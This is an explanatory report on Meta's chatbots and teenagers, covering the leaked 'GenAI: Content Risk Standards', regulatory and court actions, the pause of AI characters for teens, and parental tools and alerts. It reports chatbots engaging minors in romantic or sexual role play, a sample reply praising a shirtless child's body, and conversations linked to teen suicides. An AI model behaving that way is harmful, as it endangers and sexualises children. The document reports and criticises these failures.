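# Meta's parental controls for teenagers' chats with AI characters

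## The leaked chatbot rules and the pressure on Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, offers chatbots on its apps, and teenagers talk to them. On 17 October 2025, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced parental controls for the chatbots that Meta calls AI characters, saying parents would be able to block their teenagers' one-on-one chats with them. In January 2026, before the blocking tool had arrived, Meta said it would remove all teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. The October announcement followed two months of bad press and official inquiries, which began when the news agency Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules on what a chatbot could say to a child.

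### The chatbots and the accounts

An AI character is a chatbot with a name and a personality. Meta makes some, users make others with Meta's AI Studio tool, and people message them much as they would a friend. "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl" were two of the characters available in the summer of 2025. Meta AI, the company's general-purpose assistant, is a separate product. The leaked rules applied to both the characters and the assistant, but the off switch Meta announced in October 2025 covered only the characters.

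"AI companion" is a looser term for a chatbot that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance, or that a company designed for those purposes. Laws and bills define it differently. Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group for children's media safety, surveyed teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. That figure covers every company's chatbots, not only Meta's.

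Meta puts users aged 13 to 17 into Teen Accounts, which have restrictions on by default. The accounts limit who can contact a teenager and what the teenager sees, and they let parents set time limits (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Instagram launched them in September 2024 and Meta extended them to Facebook and Messenger in April 2025, according to the trade site PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. Meta's parental controls work through supervision, an optional link between a parent's account and a teenager's. Parents who haven't set up this link can't use the controls, though the default restrictions still apply to their teenager.

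### What the rules allowed

Reuters published its report on 14 August 2025. Meta's document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and defined which chatbot replies the company's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its AI products. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

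The rules gave examples of what a chatbot could say to a child. It could praise a child's attractiveness, and one acceptable reply told a shirtless eight-year-old that every inch of the child was a masterpiece. The rules forbade describing a child under 13 in terms that suggested sexual desirability. Because Instagram and Facebook require users to be at least 13, the one prohibition that Reuters quoted covered only children too young to be allowed on the apps, not the teenagers Meta admits.

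Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said other company policies banned both content that sexualises children and sexual role play between adults and minors. He called the examples in the standards "erroneous" and inconsistent with those policies. He told Reuters that Meta had removed the passages and should never have allowed such conversations. He also conceded that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently.

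Meta's description of the passages as "erroneous" is questionable because, according to the document itself, the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. The most charitable reading is probably that reviewers missed the passages in a 200-page document. But Meta deleted them only after Reuters sent questions about them, and it declined to provide the revised version, so outsiders could not check what had replaced them. Stone also said that the company had not revised other passages Reuters had raised. One rule Reuters described let Meta AI write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

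In Meta's defence, the standards included a caveat that acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal or even preferable. They set the outer limit of what a chatbot could do and were not instructions to flirt. That distinction is real but perhaps less comforting than it sounds, because a contractor following the standards would pass a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, and presumably nobody would then train the model to stop producing it.

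Meta had already been warned in April 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's chatbots included overtly sexualised underage characters. The newspaper also found that the chatbots engaged in sexual role play with users of all ages, according to Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026). On their own, these findings could be explained by poor enforcement of decent rules. After August, that explanation no longer worked for romantic talk, because the written rules permitted it.

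### Washington's response

Josh Hawley (2025), the Republican senator who chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the next day. He announced an investigation into whether Meta's AI products enabled exploitation or other criminal harm to children, and whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. (In his outrage he ran two of the examples together, attaching to the eight-year-old a "work of art" phrase that the standards gave as a separate example.)

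He gave Meta until 19 September to produce every draft and version of the standards, a list of the products they governed, and its safety reviews and incident reports concerning minors. He asked how Meta blocked romantic exchanges with users under 18, and what it did when it did not know a user's age. He also wanted the statements about the safety of minors that Meta had made or drafted for regulators, Congress and the public, and enough documents to establish who had decided to change the rules, when and why. He told Meta to preserve everything relevant, including messages on personal devices that staff used for work.

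By early December 2026, the investigation appears to have produced no published report or release of Meta's documents, and it is unclear how much Meta handed over. Hawley has focused on legislation, chiefly the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from AI companions.

Meta moved faster than Congress, announcing limits for teenagers at the end of August 2025. The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) summarised a TechCrunch report on the changes. Meta was retraining its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or engage in romantic or sexual talk with them, and to point them to professional help when these subjects came up. It also limited teenagers to characters built around education and creativity. A Meta spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate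 and called the new limits "interim changes".

The two safeguards worked differently, and neither gave parents a role. Retraining works only as well as the model follows its training, and Stone had just conceded that enforcement was inconsistent. Cutting off access to a character is cruder but more dependable, provided Meta knows that the user is a teenager.

On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies were Meta, Instagram, Alphabet, Character Technologies, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so the companies had to answer, but it had not found that they did anything wrong.

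Five days later, Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on the harms of AI chatbots. Parents testified, including a mother whose son had died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot on Character.AI and a father whose son had died after confiding in ChatGPT. Neither death involved a Meta product, but the hearing added to the pressure on Meta, which now faced questions about suicide as well as flirtation. Mosseri and Wang announced the parental controls a month later.

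### What the New Mexico case disclosed

The fullest answer so far to Hawley's question about who made the decisions came from a lawsuit that began before the chatbots were an issue. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that its platforms were a breeding ground for child predators and that the company misled users about safety. His office obtained internal emails and messages about the chatbots through legal discovery, and it put some of them into a court filing on 26 January 2026, a week before the trial opened. The charge against Zuckerberg was only the state's allegation at that point, though Aaj TV's headline attributes it to the court.

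The messages date from early 2024, when Meta was releasing the chatbots, and concern two problems. One was adults having romantic chats with characters presented as minors. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that he did not consider such a product "advisable or defensible", and Antigone Davis, its global head of safety, agreed that it sexualised minors. Zuckerberg seems to have accepted this. In February an employee relayed his view that adults should not have romantic chats with under-18 characters, and that Meta should block explicit conversations with "at least younger teens".

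The other problem was teenagers' own chats with romantic chatbots, and the messages about it are worse for Meta. Notes of a meeting on 20 February 2024 record that Zuckerberg wanted the company to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to frame the matter around choice and non-censorship. In March two employees discussed work on romance chatbots that Meta would allow for users under 18. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried in an email that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products known for that.

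Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking documents. He said even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not create underage chatbots for romance. This fairly describes the February message but does not address the March message. Stone's reported reply also does not address parental controls.

The state's evidence is also limited, because none of the documents it cited was written by Zuckerberg. The claim about parental controls is one employee's account of what other managers said he had decided, and managers who disliked the idea had an obvious reason to attribute the decision to him. Still, the meeting notes from a few weeks earlier also describe him as favoring a permissive approach. It seems more likely than not that he rejected the controls, but his reasons and the exact proposal he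 considered remain unknown.

The date is better supported than the attribution. By March 2024, Meta staff had asked for an off switch for parents and failed to get one, nineteen months before Mosseri and Wang announced theirs. The staff proposal, if read literally, was also broader, since it would have let parents turn off all generative AI, including the assistant.

### The verdict and the decree

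The case went to trial in two phases. In the first, from 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury considered whether Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law by misrepresenting or omitting the risks of its platforms. It found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The state had sought roughly $2.1 billion, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators*. The judge had told jurors to count how many New Mexicans under 18 had used the platforms because they lacked proper information about the risks. The verdict therefore concerns what Meta told its young users about its platforms in general and is not a finding on chatbots.

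Chatbots came up directly in the second phase, which Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard without a jury in May. He ruled on 6 August, in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a public right. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for treatment, screening and prevention, and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for minors in the state. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* likens this second sum to the cost of an environmental cleanup, whereas the jury's penalty punished past conduct.

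Three of the decree's 201 numbered paragraphs set out the ruling on chatbots. Biedscheid observed that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet had "expressed exasperated surprise" that people misused its chatbots. He thought such misuse was entirely foreseeable. Meta must now prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. The wording covers Meta's AI chatbots in general, so it applies to the assistant as well as the characters.

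That order gives parents no say over romantic chatbot talk and puts the whole duty on Meta. Elsewhere in the decree, Biedscheid relied on parents a good deal. For instance, a teenager needs a parent's consent to loosen the default privacy settings or display the number of likes on a post. Biedscheid agreed with a theme that ran throughout the trial, that teenagers, parents, teachers, other community members and Meta all have roles in keeping children safe. But he added that Meta's platforms create the need for protection, and that the company's poor disclosure of the risks had hindered everyone else from doing their part.

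Biedscheid's order has gaps. It excludes WhatsApp, although Meta's chatbots run there too, and its ban depends on Meta knowing who is under 18. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe for adolescents, but concluded that federal children's privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children, even to check their ages. Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026) reported that Meta had claimed in its filings that it would have to withdraw from the state if a court required age verification. Biedscheid settled for measures that Meta itself had proposed, which he described as "far from ideal or sufficient". One of them helps with the problem of identifying minors. Where Meta believes a user is under 18 but cannot estimate a precise age, it must treat the user as a minor until the user proves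 otherwise.

After a $17 billion multistate settlement with Meta, nearly every state attorney general still asked Congress for stronger online protections for minors, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reported that a judge ordered the payment in October 2026 in a different case, about privacy and content moderation on Facebook.

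In the child safety case, Meta said it would appeal the verdict and the August ruling, and Torrez told Good Morning America that he expected the appeals to take months or years. The obligations last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Without a pause, Meta must give the court its first compliance report by 31 December 2026.

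## What Meta promised in October 2025 and what it delivered

Meta's staff had failed to get an off switch for parents in early 2024. On 17 October 2025 the company promised a narrower one, along with two other tools. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, said parents would be able to:

- turn off all of their teenager's one-on-one chats with AI characters
- block particular characters, if they didn't want to turn off all of them
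- see the topics their teenager was discussing, both with the characters and with Meta AI.

All three were supervision tools, so a parent who had not linked accounts would get none of them. Meta planned to release them first on Instagram in early 2026, in English, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. None of the tools was available when Meta announced them, although eWeek headlined its article *Meta Rolls Out New AI Parental Controls Amid Rising Concerns*.

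The off switch did not cover Meta AI. Mosseri and Wang said the assistant would stay available for information and education, with default protections for teenagers. There is a reasonable case for treating an assistant that helps with homework differently from a character such as "Step Mom". But a lonely teenager can confide in the assistant too, and the leaked rules on romantic talk had applied to both products.

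The option to block particular characters would probably have mattered less than the off switch. Since August, Meta had restricted teenagers to a limited group of characters it considered suitable, so parents would have been choosing only among those, not among all the characters that users had created.

Mosseri and Wang said that restriction was one of several protections already in place, along with the August change to how the chatbots handled self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. Supervising parents could already see whether their teenager was chatting with characters, and could limit time on an app to as little as 15 minutes a day. The limit covered the whole app, including time spent talking to chatbots, so a parent who objected only to the chatbots would have had to limit the rest of Instagram too.

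Finally, Meta used age prediction to find likely teenagers among accounts with adult birthdays, and applied the same protections to them.

### The film-rating standard

Earlier that week Meta had adopted a new standard, based on film ratings, for what its chatbots could tell teenagers. The goal was to keep chatbots from giving teenagers replies that would feel out of place in a film suitable for a 13-year-old. Meta had begun applying the standard in English in the same four countries. It was also introducing similar settings for the posts and videos that teenagers see on Instagram. *Setting the scene*, by the psychologist Rodgers (2025), explained those settings to parents on Meta's website.

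The standard was originally called PG-13, after the American film rating that cautions parents about material unsuitable for children under 13. The rating belongs to the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the Hollywood studios' trade body. eWeek reported that Teen Accounts already restricted content to "PG-13 standards". On 16 April 2026 Meta added a correction to the October announcement, saying the correction reflected a recent agreement with the MPA. Meta acknowledged that it had not worked with the MPA on the settings, and that the MPA was neither rating Instagram content nor endorsing Meta's approach. It said it had drawn on the MPA's public guidelines and parents' feedback. The announcement now refers to "movie ratings for ages 13+" instead.

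The correction seems to have changed only the label, since Meta did not announce any change to the chatbots' replies. It still matters to parents, who might reasonably have assumed that an outside body with decades of experience was checking the results, when in fact Meta decides what is suitable for a 13-year-old.

Film ratings are also an awkward fit for chatbots. Raters can watch a finished film before its release, but a chatbot writes each new reply to a particular teenager. Many films for 13-year-olds contain a harmless love story, but Meta got into trouble because its chatbots played the boyfriend. A film standard alone would not rule that out, so Meta needs a separate rule. In *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), Meta gave two examples of its limits for teenagers, saying it trains Meta AI not to have romantic or sexual conversations with them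 and not to give them recipes for alcoholic drinks.

### The pause in January 2026

The new tools were due in early 2026. Instead, on 23 January, Meta added an update to the October announcement saying it was building a new version of the characters and would "temporarily" pause teenagers' access to the existing ones. The worldwide pause would begin in the coming weeks and cover everyone who had given Meta a teenager's birthday, and people who claimed to be adults but whom age prediction identified as likely teenagers. Meta AI remained available to these users. The promised parental controls would apply to the new characters once they were ready.

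So the block that was going to be optional for parents applied to all teenagers, including those whose parents had never heard of supervision. This was stronger protection than the off switch, which would have started in four countries and only for supervised teenagers whose parents decided to use it. The pause also overrode parents who were happy for their children to chat with a character about football or algebra, though that seems a small loss when Meta AI can discuss both.

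Meta's stated reason explains only part of the decision. If the company was about to replace the characters, it made sense not to build controls for the old ones, but that doesn't explain why it took them away from teenagers in the meantime and left them available to adults. The American Bazaar (2026) noted that Meta acted days before the New Mexico trial, and read the pause as a strategic shift more than a routine product update. The dates support this reading. The state filed the messages about the rejected parental controls three days after the update, and the trial opened ten days after the update. Meta had handed over those messages itself, so it presumably expected the state to use them. None of this proves why Meta acted, but the trial probably influenced at least the timing.

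By early October 2026, more than eight months later, the characters had apparently not returned for teenagers. According to Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, which the company revised in mid-2026, teenagers can chat with Meta AI but still cannot chat with AI characters. Meta has also removed the links that took under-18s to AI Studio.

Meta does not appear to have released the off switch or the block on particular characters by then either. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes two features of the parental controls Meta added to another app on 5 October, and neither is a switch for characters. A switch has nothing to turn off while the pause lasts, but the promise will matter again if the characters come back. Meta did not say in January whether teenagers would then have access by default, with parents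 able to refuse, or would need a parent's permission first. Access by default would give unsupervised teenagers less protection than the pause does.

### What topic insights show a parent

Meta delivered the third promised tool only for Meta AI, because teenagers no longer had access to AI characters. It launched topic insights in April 2026 for supervising parents in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil, and said it would extend the tool worldwide within weeks. According to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, parents who supervise a teenager on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram see a new Insights tab. Each app's tab lists the topics the teenager has raised with Meta AI in that app over the past seven days.

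Meta sorts questions into 16 broad topics, such as School, Entertainment, Technology and Spirituality, and shows parents at most ten at a time. Parents do not see the teenager's messages or Meta AI's replies. Teenagers can see the same list.

One of the examples on Meta's help page shows how little a parent learns from this. A teenager tells Meta AI that a friend is having a hard time because his siblings often ignore him, and asks how to make him feel better. Meta's system files the question under "Relationships", and that word is what appears on the parent's list. If the parent taps on it, Meta shows the sub-topics that belong to Relationships:

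- couples
- families
- friendships
- interactions with AI
- parenting
- relationship struggles
- self-identity
- community relationships.

The list shows all eight sub-topics every time, whichever one the teenager asked about. The parent can't tell that the question was about a friend, that it involved siblings, or that the teenager was trying to be kind. The list would be the same if the teenager had asked about a painful break-up, being gay, or falling in love with a chatbot. An anxious parent could easily mistake the sub-topics for a record of what their child had been asking. Meta warns against this in a note on the help page, although the note's example mistakenly treats "interactions with AI" as part of Entertainment.

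Other topics are just as broad. Health and Well-being covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery, so chats about a sprained ankle and a drug problem can produce the same entry. Writing includes both romantic and academic writing.

This vagueness protects teenagers' privacy. A 16-year-old may have good reasons not to want a parent to read questions about sexuality or faith, and might stop asking them if the parent could. But the vagueness also makes topic insights a poor way to notice trouble, especially the kind that led to the controls. Meta's system also can't classify very short messages, which are probably common in companionable chat. If a teenager only sends things like "hey, whatsup?", the parent may see "No topics available yet".

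The list shown to parents includes the topics of questions that Meta AI declines to answer. This is useful, since a refusal may well mean that the teenager asked about something sensitive, but parents cannot tell a refused question from an ordinary one on the same topic.

Meta presents the list more as a prompt for conversation than as a monitoring tool. It worked with the Cyberbullying Research Center on questions parents can ask their teenagers, one of which opens with a topic from the list. The accompanying advice is to look at the topics together and not to build a case against the teenager. This is sensible and probably the best use of such a coarse list, but it requires the parent to check at least once a week and the teenager to be willing to talk.

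### Alerts about suicide and self-harm

Meta decided that parents needed to know more when teenagers' AI chats suggested suicide, and on 16 July 2026 it launched alerts that were not among its October promises. They grew out of alerts Meta announced in February 2026 for parents whose teenagers repeatedly searched Instagram for terms related to suicide or self-harm. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that the company was working on similar notifications for conversations with AI. OpenAI had already announced parental controls with notifications for ChatGPT in 2025, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026).

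An alert begins with a separate AI system that Meta built to look for signs of risk in teenagers' chats with Meta AI. The company developed the signals with parents and experts. Its example is a teenager making a clear reference to hurting themselves, even a subtle one. It is hard to say what would be both clear and subtle, which suggests that the judgment is difficult. The search alerts depend on several searches within a short time, but Meta mentions no similar requirement for the chat alerts.

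A person then reviews every flagged chat before Meta contacts the parent. Meta sends the alert even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, accepting that this will alarm some parents unnecessarily. The parent also receives expert advice on how to talk to the teenager. Meta has not said whether the alert quotes the chat or how long the review takes. The unknown review time is more worrying, because a delay could endanger a teenager in crisis.

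Human review can prevent false alarms, but it can't catch what the AI system misses, because reviewers see only flagged chats. Meta's policy of erring on the side of caution therefore applies only after the system has flagged a chat. Meta published no figures on how often the system misses chats it should flag. The company also tied human review to a period in which it is still improving detection, so it is unclear whether people will keep checking every alert.

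At launch, the alerts were available to parents who use Instagram supervision in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta said it would extend them to supervising parents worldwide by the end of 2026. Teenagers without supervision get only what Meta AI already offered, a referral to a crisis helpline and encouragement to talk to a trusted adult. In July, Meta was also building a way to contact the emergency services when a chat suggests an imminent risk of suicide. This would cover adults as well as teenagers, so it should not depend on a parent setting anything up. Meta already contacts the emergency services about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and counted more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025.

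Meta also asked more than 75 clinicians who specialise in teenagers' mental health to review Meta AI's responses to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm. One improvement that came from the review was for Meta AI to acknowledge a teenager's feelings and not end the conversation too abruptly. This corrects a plausible side effect of the earlier safeguards. Meta had spent a year training its chatbots to steer away from these subjects, and a distressed teenager could easily feel shut out by that.

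### Limited Content and the Meta AI app

In the same July announcement, Meta gave parents some influence over the assistant's replies. Teen Accounts start in the 13+ setting, and parents who supervise a teenager on Instagram can choose a stricter one called Limited Content. This setting originally covered what teenagers saw on Instagram, but since July it has also made Meta AI decline a wider range of prompts. Parents still cannot turn the assistant off, and Limited Content is the closest option they have. Meta decides which extra prompts the assistant will refuse, and the announcement did not list them.

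The April tools still left a gap because they covered only chats inside Facebook, Messenger and Instagram, while Meta also offers the assistant in a separate app. A supervised teenager could apparently have asked questions in the Meta AI app without a parent seeing the topics. Meta began closing the gap on 5 October 2026. Parents who turn on supervision in the Meta AI app can see the past seven days' topics, but not the conversations, and can switch the teenager to Limited Content. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) described the launch as global, unlike the earlier one, which began in a handful of English-speaking countries.

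### The settlement with the states

Meta made some of its other promises to parents legally binding in August 2026, when it settled with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. Law360 put the settlement at $17 billion, while Meta put it at about $18 billion. It resolved claims that Meta's social media platforms were addictive and harmful to children. Most of its terms last ten years, and they apply to under-18s on Facebook and Instagram in the participating states and territories.

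Meta agreed to encourage parents to set up supervision and to give more information to those who do. According to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), the company will notify these parents when their teenager links a secondary account or interacts with a potentially suspicious one. It will also send them periodic updates on the teenager's usage and on any attempt to change the protective settings.

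The terms on age checks may matter more for AI characters, because the January pause works only if Meta knows who is a teenager. Meta agreed to strengthen the technology that finds 13- to 17-year-olds who gave adult birthdays, and to improve its detection of children under 13. On 26 August, a federal judge entered the settlement as a consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides have accepted. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* reported that the judgment contains numerical accuracy limits and provides for an independent auditor. Before the judgment, Meta had been largely free to decide how good its age checks needed to be. In return, the attorneys general gave up their child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs for its model that detects under-13s. Children's privacy law had also been the obstacle to age verification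 in New Mexico.

The terms do not seem to cover chatbots directly. Meta's detailed summary of them includes nothing about AI characters, Meta AI or topic insights. Two of the terms could still affect AI chats, depending on how the parties interpret them. The first requires Meta to keep teenagers in the 13+ content settings by default, and Meta has said elsewhere that the 13+ setting applies to Meta AI. The second sets a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which a teenager can turn off only with a parent's permission. The limit excludes direct messaging so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family, but Meta has not explained whether it would also exclude conversations with Meta AI as messaging.

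The attorneys general do not appear to think they have dealt with chatbots. On the day of the settlement, Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, said chatbots "pose a comparable concern" to social media. Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expected the states to put more pressure on chatbot developers.

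## Parental choice, a ban for minors, and the objections to both

Meta's October 2025 plan let parents decide whether their teenagers could chat with AI characters. Some senators and bereaved parents would prefer that companies bar all minors from AI companions, even those whose parents would allow it. Civil-liberties groups oppose such a ban but also oppose a bill that would write parental control into federal law.

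### The case for leaving it to parents

Mosseri and Wang began with the benefits to teenagers, saying that AI could teach them skills such as coding and graphic design and help with difficult subjects after school. They thought that with suitable limits it could add to ordinary learning, but they did not want it to replace critical thinking or real-life relationships. If they are right, a teenager who loses access loses something valuable, so it makes sense for Meta to remove the worst risks by default and leave the remaining decisions to parents, who know the child.

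Larry Magid, who runs the online safety non-profit ConnectSafely, put more weight on the differences between children. Magid (2025), in *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters*, warned against confusing how severe a harm is with how common it is. Most young people have good experiences with chatbots and some have bad ones, he argued, so parents should judge by their own child and not by news stories about rare tragedies. (He disclosed that ConnectSafely advises Meta, Character.AI and OpenAI and has received money from them.)

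It is hard for parents to foresee a rare and severe harm. A parent who has noticed nothing wrong has no reason to turn a chatbot off, and a teenager who confides in one secretly gives the parent no sign of a problem.

Coding and homework help, the examples Meta gives, are good reasons to keep its assistant, Meta AI, but weak reasons to let a 14-year-old chat with the character "Russian Girl". It is also odd, for a policy of parental choice, that parents can't turn off the assistant and haven't been able to turn on the characters since the January 2026 pause, when Meta began applying one rule on characters to every family.

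The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a more consistent case because it defends companions themselves. According to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, young people use them for advice, emotional support, social practice and fun, and most treat them as tools rather than friends. Companions are available at any hour and put less pressure on a shy teenager than a real conversation. ITIF adds that two 16-year-olds can differ greatly in maturity, and that children should gain independence as they grow. Parents can adjust to each child's maturity in a way that a law for all minors can't.

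Parental controls still require a company to know which users are children. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) describes ITIF's proposed solution, a "child flag". Congress would require phones and computers to offer a setting that marks the user as underage. The device would send this signal to apps and websites, and those with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child. A parent would set the flag once per device, and nobody would have to show ID to a chatbot company.

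This is a good idea that would make a parent's job easier and spare Meta some guessing about ages. But the flag is optional, so a teenager would look like an adult to every app if their parents never set it or if they borrowed an unflagged phone. ITIF's list of benefits also includes companions serving as therapists for minors, which seems its weakest item. The two deaths that parents described to the Senate in September 2025 followed long or confiding conversations with chatbots.

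### What child-safety groups said about the announcement

Child-safety groups criticized Meta's controls in October 2025. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called them "an insufficient, reactive concession", according to the Associated Press story in Newsday. He also complained that Meta was taking months to release them and said its chatbots "are not safe for anyone under 18." Common Sense Media objects to Meta's AI assistant as well as its companion-like chatbots. If Steyer is right, the chatbots should be off by default for minors, because a parent shouldn't have to opt a child out of an unsafe product.

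Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said Meta's announcements were about "forestalling legislation that Meta doesn't want to see" and reassuring worried parents (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*). Golin was responding to the PG-13 announcement, which came three days before the one on parental controls, but his remark fits both.

He may well be right about the motive, but tools built to avoid a law can still work. Meta also does not oppose all legislation. Meta (2024) told parents that it supported federal standards on parental approval, parental controls and age verification for every app (although it later told a New Mexico court that mandatory age verification would force it to leave the state). Golin could fairly answer that Meta would choose a law built around parental approval, since such a law keeps the product on the market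 and leaves the decision to parents.

### The GUARD Act

On 28 October 2025, eleven days after Meta's announcement, Hawley, the Republican senator already investigating Meta's chatbots, introduced the GUARD Act, which would forbid companies to offer AI companions to anyone under 18. His co-sponsors include Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut.

Supporters of a ban argue that parental controls are too much work for parents, who have to know that a chatbot exists, find the setting, and repeat this for every other app that adds a chatbot. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative think tank, called this "a near impossible task" when it proposed a similar law for states to adopt. EPPC's *Model Legislation* would put the burden on the companies, as many states already do with pornography sites. A ban would also cover teenagers whose parents are absent, overworked or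 uninterested, whom Meta's supervision tools don't help. Those teenagers may be the most likely to look for company in a chatbot.

Everything then depends on what counts as a companion. Under the U.S. Senate text of May 2026, it is a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user, and that also does at least one of the following:

- persistently gives replies suggesting affection or attachment to the user, or "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user"
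- keeps up a lasting persona or identity, and claims to be sentient, a character from fiction or some kind of social being.

Most of Meta's AI characters would probably meet this definition, although one that only explained algebra might not. It is less clear whether Meta AI would. If a teenager told the assistant that he had no friends, and it replied sympathetically and asked how long he had felt that way, a court could reasonably call that an emotional interaction involving an emotional disclosure. The ban might therefore cover Meta AI, which Meta refuses to let parents turn off. It might also push Meta to make the assistant respond less warmly, just after clinicians had led the company to make it acknowledge teenagers' feelings.

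When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account. They could restore an account only after verifying that its owner was an adult, and would have to repeat the check periodically. Companies could accept a government identity document, use age information from a bank, device or app store account based on such a document, or use another commercially reasonable method, but a typed birthday would not be enough. Meta currently treats people as adults if they say they are, unless its age prediction suggests otherwise. The bill would instead lock everyone out of companions until they showed that they were adults. Each violation could cost a company up to $250,000, and both the US attorney general and the states could sue.

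The bill also contains criminal offences that apply to chatbots generally, including assistants. A company could be fined up to $250,000 for offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to kill or injure themselves. These offences would not cover romantic talk that stops short of explicit sex, such as the leaked rules allowed, so only the ban on companions would address it.

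The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026. The vote was 22-0, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The unanimous vote somewhat overstates the agreement, since Roll Call reported that Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted yes but still had concerns about data privacy and security.

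The GUARD Act does not appear to have had a vote in the full Senate by early December 2026. The House passed its own package of child-safety measures in late June, but some of them differed from the Senate's versions (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). On 17 November, Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026) reported that senators still hoped to pass online safety measures through the annual defence bill. If the GUARD Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

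### Objections to the ban

ITIF's main complaint is that the bill gives parents no way to consent to a teenager using a companion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives examples of families who might want to allow it. In one, a companion helps an isolated teenager practise talking to people. In another, a parent deployed with the military sets up an AI storyteller for a younger child. The bill is stricter than EFF suggests when it describes age checks as a hurdle for such families. Even with a parent's help, a child could not get past the check, which is meant to identify children and keep them out.

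This is a real drawback, but it doesn't settle the matter, since parents already can't authorise a shop to sell cigarettes to their 15-year-old. The disagreement is largely about whether an AI companion is more like a cigarette or a novel. Hawley starts from the first view and ITIF from the second.

The age checks would also burden adults. EFF points out that millions of Americans lack current identity documents or an account at a major bank, and that others will stay away if they have to identify themselves. ITIF thinks the courts would probably strike down the ban under the First Amendment because it restricts a wide range of speech. It also argues that teenagers can easily evade many verification methods, in which case adults would give up some privacy for little protection.

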